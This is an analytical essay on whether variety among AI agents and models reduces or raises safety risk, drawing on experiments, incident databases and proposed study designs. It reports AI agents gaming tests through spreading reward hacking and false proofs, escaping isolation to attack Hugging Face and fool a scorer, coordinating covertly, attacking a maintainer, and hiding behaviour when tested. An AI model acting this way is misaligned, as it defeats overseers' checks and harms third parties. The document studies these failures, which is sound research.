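Companies increasingly assign several agents to one job and let them comment on one another's work. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied such teams in programming, hiring and the review of scientific papers. Over five rounds, the agents scored the work, read the team's scores and comments, and scored it again. The spread of scores within a team typically fell by at least half.

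The programming teams cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But some kinds of flaw became more common in the code reviewers approved, and several of these were the same whichever model the team used. In the hiring teams, the researchers told one agent to favour candidates who fitted stereotypes, then withdrew the instruction after two rounds. By then the other agents had picked up the bias, and they kept it. In the reviewing teams, the gap between the agents' highest- and lowest-rated research fields widened with each round.

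Ganesh and colleagues then gave different roles in each team to different models. The same failures appeared, and they concluded that mixing models had no noticeable benefit. They tested only open-weight models, and only teams that passed the discussion back to every member. Sharing the discussion probably matters a great deal, because the calculations that favour varied reviewers assume that each one judges alone. By the second round, two different models have read the same comments, so their scores are no longer independent. The scores varied most in the first round, so a company that wants a second opinion should collect it before the agents talk.

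Whether the bias lasts may also depend on the set-up. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), groups of 12 copies of one model largely returned to their earlier judgments after hostile members left.

Adding a different model to a group of agents that discuss their answers can help the group, provided the added model is honest. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer mathematics questions, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They compared groups of three copies of one model with groups of two copies of that model and one outside model. The outside model was honest in some debates and had instructions to argue for a wrong answer in others. The table gives the final accuracy of the original model's copies. The last column, calculated from the others, gives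 the probability of the outside model being hostile above which including it would lower expected accuracy.

| Original model and task | Three copies | Honest outsider | Hostile outsider | Break-even chance of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 96% |
| Small Llama, school arithmetic | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 34% |

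The strongest model gained from an honest outsider and lost almost nothing to a hostile one. The weakest model lost about twice as much to the hostile outsider as it gained from the honest one.

Nilayam and colleagues give much higher break-even figures of 98%, 88% and 77%, because they measure the share of an agent's answer changes that were for the worse. For the larger Llama, that share was already 89% among copies, so a hostile outsider could hardly raise it. But the share doesn't reflect how often agents change their answers. The hostile outsider made the Llama copies do so far more often, and changes for the worse rose from 11% to 40% of all opportunities.

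They also tested teams that already had a hostile member. With two honest Llama copies and a hostile one, at least one honest agent ended up wrong on 31% of the questions that both had initially answered correctly. When the researchers replaced one honest copy with an honest outside model, the figure fell to 6%. The improvements were smaller with GPT-4.1. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of variety, because the honest agents in the second team include the outside model, which was probably better at mathematics than the copy it replaced. An outside model with different weaknesses but no more skill at mathematics might help less.

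A hostile agent also did damage when it was a copy of the same model as its teammates. Adding one to the Llama team raised the rate at which honest copies gave up correct answers from 14% to 31%.

### Traders who think alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what happens when many AI agents trade in the same market. They split each agent's trades into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The rest is everything else, such as a reaction to recent trends. If N agents' remaining trades each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

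(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second doesn't. The expression is another way of writing the formula for the effective number of judges.

Ross and colleagues asked seven models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and averaging across more models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging any number of such models therefore reduces variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

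More capable models traded more alike. The average capability of a pair explained 48% of the variation in how closely their trades matched with one measure of capability, and 58% with another. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This agrees with the research on shared mistakes in tests, and it suggests that buying models from several companies may not give a market much variety. But the seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, and only about three of those pairs came from a single company, so a moderate effect of the developer could easily have gone unnoticed.

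The researchers then simulated a market in which the true value of an asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They filled it with varying proportions of AI agents and traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. With AI agents alone, the average error was 1.3 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most heavily on any gap it saw between price and value. The agents' similarity did no harm in this market because their shared view of the asset's value was correct.

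In another simulation, every agent read eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Here, each additional AI agent made the market worse. When all the traders were AI agents, the error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Gemini traded in the right direction 68% of the time, Haiku 54% and Sonnet 42%. With neutral comments, all three did so every time. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether the agents followed instructions.

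Each simulated market contained only one family of AI models alongside the random traders, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have done better. The theory of Ross and colleagues suggests that a mixture would remove similarity caused by shared training, but not similarity caused by shared circumstances. If every trader reads the same false report, a market with ten models may fail much like a market with one. Varying the traders' news sources might protect the market better than varying the models.

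### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn bad conduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. About 80% of the agents ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

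Working alone, Luna agents cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The team instructions also included a statement that the system would accept any code that passed the tests. Once a teammate's successful cheat appeared in the team's records, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the records still cheated.

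Other models responded very differently. One accepted cheat in the records raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

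Vaid did not test a team that combined Luna with Opus, but results from 12 networks of 256 agents hint at how resistant members might affect the rest. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, and 64 others, a quarter of the network, always submitted honest code. Cheating still spread, from 11% of the other agents in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

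In the Yunnan rice fields, resistant plants protected the others just by standing between them. Honest agents that kept quiet protected others much less, and may even have done harm. In a separate experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, while those that saw nothing never cheated. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In Vaid's smaller teams, 20% cheated after a warning if the system had not yet accepted the cheat, and 82% if it had. So resistant models may need a way to warn others, and people may have to arrange for others to hear the warnings early.

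The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, a swarm of AI agents began cheating without anyone planting the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents, which all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro but had different personas. The agents could send messages and study every proof that the automatic grader had accepted. They solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, others copied its method, and within 27 minutes the swarm had false proofs of the other 34.

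The copies behaved in different ways. According to The Next Web, 9% exploited the flaw readily and another 5% did so after first refusing. A further 24% objected by investigating the false proofs, warning others, filing complaints or organising a boycott. The remaining 62% never noticed. Nobody was reading the complaints during the run.

This complicates the argument that copies of one model count as little more than a single chance of failure. The copies had different personas and had worked on different problems, and only one of them had to find the flaw. A population can therefore produce an outlier even when all its agents run the same model. This population also produced critics, but they failed because they had no power to remove the false proofs.

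### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found a way to exchange messages, and this led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

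Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for at least four hours joined the attack. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. The group achieved things that METR thinks even a long-running agent working alone probably couldn't have.

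About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's safeguards for the test. The attackers were therefore close to a monoculture, though a second model from the same developer joined in. The internal model was not necessarily more inclined to attack, because it may also have made up most of the agents that OpenAI launched.

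In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson treats the attack as a correlated failure, meaning that when one copy goes wrong in a situation, others in the same situation are likely to do the same. Some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents on the board were probably no more than about 6% of those launched. The 90% who joined the attack came from this unusual group, so we can't infer from that figure how readily an ordinary copy would have joined.

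Besides having the same weights, the agents faced the same kind of test, many were stuck for the same reason, and a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped them all. Copies with unrelated jobs would have had less to gain from working together, and different models in the same position might well have cooperated. Anderson describes another case where copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents during security testing, when they were supposed to work separately. Using another developer's model therefore doesn't guarantee that agents won't behave this way.

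The OpenAI incident and the DeepMind swarm show that near-copies can cause serious harm together, and that bad conduct can spread quickly among them. Neither case has a comparison group of mixed models, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the similarity. A mixed population might have contained more agents that refused, or more that thought of the attack sooner.

Similarity between agents also complicated the investigation. Its records included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and one summary failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught no deliberate lies but could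 not rule them out. Anderson argues that an agent's monitor should always run on a different model from the agent, ideally one from a different family.

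## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Supporters of either view can cite the attack on Hugging Face, because some agents had to discover how to exchange messages before hundreds of near-copies could join in. A fair test needs predictions that both sides accept before anyone sees the results.

The table gives predictions about serious incidents in populations that differ in variety but have the same number of systems and the same average disposition.

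| | If variety is mainly a danger | If variety is mainly a protection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Higher in more varied populations | No higher, because systems stop one another's attempts |
| Size of the largest incidents | No smaller in more varied populations | Smaller in more varied populations |
| Clustering in time | Incidents mostly occur singly | Incidents come in bursts, especially among near-copies |
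| Share traced to one unusual system | Large, and larger with more variety | Small, even with more variety |
| Share traced to a flaw common to many systems | Small | Large, and smaller with more variety |

The number of incidents is a weak test of the protective view, because many of its supporters accept that varied systems will fail more often and expect only that the failures will stay small. More incidents would count against those who also expect the systems to stop one another.

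The share of harm attributed to each cause depends on whether researchers count incidents or add up the damage. Suppose 90 incidents come from unusual systems and do 1 unit of damage each, while 10 come from flaws that many systems share and do 100 units each. Unusual systems then cause 90% of the incidents but only about 8% of the damage, so both sides could claim to be right unless they had agreed on a measure beforehand.

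Clustering also needs a definition. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the variance of the weekly count is about equal to its average, so a variance well above the average indicates clustering. For example, twenty incidents in ten weeks average two a week, but if all twenty fall in one week, the variance is 36, or 18 times the average. A shared flaw can cause such a burst, but so can agents that copy one another's cheating, as in Vaid's experiments, or news stories that prompt people to report old cases. A burst is therefore evidence of a shared flaw only if investigators also find the cause.

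### An experiment with matched groups

In each run of an experiment, researchers could simulate a company whose AI agents order laboratory supplies and can sometimes meet a target by placing a forbidden order. Between runs, the researchers could change the number of agents, how varied the agents are, and their average disposition, one at a time.

To vary only variety, they could choose four models of similar ability. In the uniform condition, each run uses one model, and each of the four gets a quarter of the runs. In the mixed condition, every run uses all four in equal numbers. Each model supplies a quarter of the agents in both conditions, so the average ability and disposition are the same. (Tan and colleagues did something similar when they compared mixtures with the weighted average of single-model groups.)

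To vary only the number of agents, researchers could compare groups of 4 and 16, giving each group the same total computing and the same list of orders. Without this limit, the larger groups would do more work and have more opportunities for harm. But more systems usually do more work outside the laboratory, so researchers could add a condition in which each of the 16 agents gets as much computing as an agent in the smaller groups. This would show how much harm comes from the added activity.

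Average disposition is the hardest factor to vary on its own. Researchers could fine-tune all four models on the same examples of rule-breaking, but this might also make the models less capable or more alike, so they would have to remeasure capability and similarity.

AI systems sold under different brand names can still be alike. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest measuring how much agents' outputs differ and how often the agents disagree. They warn that two agents can express the same idea in different words, so a group can look more varied than it is. They also suggest testing for shared blind spots by having all the agents judge the same new kinds of fraud. If every agent confidently approves the same fraudulent payment, their other differences don't help catch it. Researchers should measure variety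 in errors separately from variety in disposition, because the view that variety prevents harm relies mostly on agents making different errors, while the view that variety makes harm more likely relies mostly on agents having different dispositions.

Before the first run, the researchers would define three outcomes:

- Any harmful act: at least one agent places a forbidden order.
- Several at once: at least three agents place forbidden orders in the same run.
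- Harm past every check: a forbidden order gets through every reviewer and reaches the supplier.

Researchers have to set the harm threshold at three in advance, because which population is safer can depend on the threshold. If they chose it after seeing the results, they could pick one that favoured either view.

The experiment would also show whether copies of a model fail separately or together. Suppose each agent running one model has a 4% chance of placing a forbidden order in a run, and agents running the other three models never do. Mixed groups have one agent from each model, while uniform groups have four copies of one model, with each model used equally often. If copies decide separately, harm occurs in 3.8% of uniform runs and 4% of mixed runs. If copies always act alike, harm occurs in only 1% of uniform runs, but all four agents place the order each time.

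### How many runs?

To tell a harm rate of p₁ from a rate of p₂, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 2% and 5%, n is about 585.

| Harm rates to tell apart | Runs needed per condition |
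|---|---|
| 10% and 25% | 97 |
| 2% and 5% | 585 |
| 0.2% and 0.5% | About 6,100 |
| 1 in a million and 2.5 in a million | About 12 million |

Two group sizes, two levels of variety and two average dispositions make eight combinations, which would take 4,680 runs with about 47,000 agents. Vaid used a little under half as many agents. About 150 runs per combination would be enough to estimate the average effect of variety, because all eight combinations contribute to that estimate, but probably not enough to show whether variety matters more in large groups.

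The researchers must use the number of runs, rather than agents, as their sample size. If the conduct of 16 agents in a run has an average correlation of 0.4, they provide only as much information as about 2.3 independent agents. Testing three outcomes gives three chances of a false alarm, and dividing the 5% false-alarm rate equally among them raises the requirement from 585 runs to about 780.

Studying harm that gets past every check takes more runs. If reviewers stop nine out of ten harmful runs, harm rates of 2% and 5% fall to 0.2% and 0.5%, and each condition needs about 6,100 runs.

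Finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that variety has no effect. If harm occurred in 2% of 585 runs in each condition, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 percentage points either way, so one true rate could still be much higher than the other.

### From small harms to catastrophes

Experiments can't measure catastrophes directly, because nobody should cause them on purpose and even safe simulations of one-in-a-million events would need millions of runs. Researchers therefore have to reason from small harms to large ones, which requires several assumptions.

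The simplest assumption is that the same share of small harms would grow into catastrophes in varied and uniform populations. On the protective view, the share would be smaller in varied ones. If a varied population had twice as many small harms but each was only a third as likely to grow, its risk of catastrophe would be a third lower, and an experiment that counted only small harms would wrongly suggest that it was more dangerous.

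For evidence about small harms to apply to large ones, both must also arise in the same way. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a biological or chemical attack as a deliberate human act that a capable model makes easier and that leads directly to harm. An experiment on agents that break rules by themselves provides little evidence about that danger. It is more relevant to a loss of control over AI systems, but complex systems can also fail when minor faults interact, and a small simulation may have too few parts for such interactions. Experiments with small groups would also miss a population threshold of the kind that Crawley and Tanaka describe.

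Finally, tests can tell the two views apart only if models behave in them as they do in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that a model that recognises a test may hide its usual behaviour, which is why they prefer to study real incidents.

### What incident databases record

Real incidents involve systems in ordinary use, but the records seldom show whether the cause was one unusual system or a common flaw. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In the field for the systems involved, some recent entries list an exact version, such as Claude Opus 4.7, but others list *Unknown generative AI tools*.

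Researchers have devised several ways to classify these incidents by cause, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses AI models to classify the reports. The project's causal labels cover when the harm arose and whether it was intentional, but not whether other systems shared the flaw. Such a label might be hard to apply consistently. When two experts rated the severity of harm in ten incidents, their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

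*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the evidence the two sides need. It collects 487 incidents involving AI agents and codes who acted, what set off the incident and whether anyone suffered real harm. In 92 cases no attacker was involved, and 87 of those did real harm. The fields it describes include the vendor but not the model. A whole campaign also gets one record, however many victims it had, so a flaw that hit 1,000 companies could count the same as one agent's mistake.

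Other collections have similar counting problems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for screenshots and transcripts of AI systems defying or deceiving their users, and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in the organisation's incident monitor that covers the whole study.

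Shaffer Shane and colleagues name the product, such as Gemini or Claude Code, in many of the incidents they describe. To avoid double counting, they merged similarly worded reports of the same product doing the same thing within 60 days. This is sensible, but it can merge separate failures of copies that share a flaw, which would hide the bursts that the protective view predicts.

Their monthly count of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts about such conduct rose 1.7-fold. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that incident counts combine how readily people report harm, how much they use AI and how much harm each use does. If reporting rose 1.7-fold and use doubled (an assumption, since companies publish little about use), a 4.9-fold rise in incidents would mean only a 1.4-fold rise in harm per use. The same uncertainty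 applies to the AI Incident Database, which added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July (Atherton's later roundup).

Naming the model doesn't remove these biases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lets readers sort 44 incidents by model. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's own safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by these numbers would partly measure how much each one discloses.

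Companies have a reason to disclose little. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, observes that a company's honest account of a failure can become evidence against it in court. Laws in the European Union and California require reports of the most serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that these laws don't require the authorities to publish the reports.

### Tracing an incident to its cause

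Investigators could recreate the situation that led to an incident and run it many times. If only the original system repeated the harmful act, the cause would probably be something unusual about that system. If ordinary copies of the same model repeated it, the flaw would be in the model. If other developers' models did too, the flaw would be more widespread.

After the maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not tell it to do anything like this. This makes a hidden tendency in the model more plausible, but only repeated runs would show whether other copies would have done the same.

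Such tests require access to the model. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Even identifying the model can take time. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the attack happened on 11 July and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The main confounder is any difference between the original situation and the copy, such as an update to the model or memories that investigators can't restore.

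### Releases and outages

Researchers could compare incidents before and after the release of an open-weight model. Suppose incidents that altered models could cause rise from 20 to 50 a month after a release, while incidents that involve only the developers' own services rise from 40 to 60. If both kinds would have grown by half without the release, it accounts for an extra 20 incidents a month.

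The main confounder is capability. Other models may improve at the same time, and the improvement may affect some kinds of incident more than others. The release also changes the number of systems and their average disposition, as well as their variety. It would be better to compare two equally capable and widely used open models, one of which people had altered in many more ways. Even then, people who want to cause harm might choose the model that is easier to alter.

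Outages and updates give evidence about shared flaws. When a popular model stops working, researchers could compare companies that rely on it alone with companies that have a backup from another developer. Companies that pay for a backup are probably more careful in other ways, so this comparison would exaggerate the benefit of variety. An outage also shows only what happens when systems stop, not what happens when they do something harmful.

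An update is more informative because it can change how every copy behaves at once. If unrelated customers all report the same new kind of harm on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause. But users may report more harm because they are watching a new version more closely, so the developer should first give the update to a random half of customers and ask both halves to report in the same way.

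### Which findings should change someone's mind?

A finding should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one view than under the other. Suppose someone gives each view a 50% chance of being right about a certain kind of harm. If a finding is four times as likely under the view that variety is dangerous as under the other view, it should raise that person's confidence in the first view to 80%.

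Someone who thinks variety is dangerous should become less confident if:

- large matched experiments with varied dispositions find no more harmful acts in mixed groups than in uniform ones;
- ordinary copies repeat most serious incidents when investigators recreate them;
- heavily altered open models cause no more harm than equally capable models that people have left alone.

It would weaken the view that variety is protective if harm got past every check as often in mixed groups of AI systems as in uniform ones, or if investigators traced most of the damage to unusual systems that the others failed to stop. More small incidents alone would be only weak evidence against it.

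Several current findings fit both views. Incident counts are rising, but so is the use of AI. Today's models share many mistakes but differ in how readily they cheat, which gives each view some support. In the DeepMind swarm, an outlier and a common weakness both contributed to the cheating.

Experiments in which mixing ordinary models reduced harm are also weak evidence against the fear that variety makes harm more likely, because that fear concerns rare systems. If one system in 10,000 is extremely dangerous, an experiment with eight models will almost certainly include none. Researchers could instead plant one dangerous system in varied and uniform groups and measure how often the others stop it. They would then need a separate estimate of how common such systems are. If variety doubled the number of dangerous systems but cut the share that got past the others from 60% to 25%, the risk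 would fall by about a sixth. If it tripled the number, with the same cut in the share, the risk would rise by a quarter.
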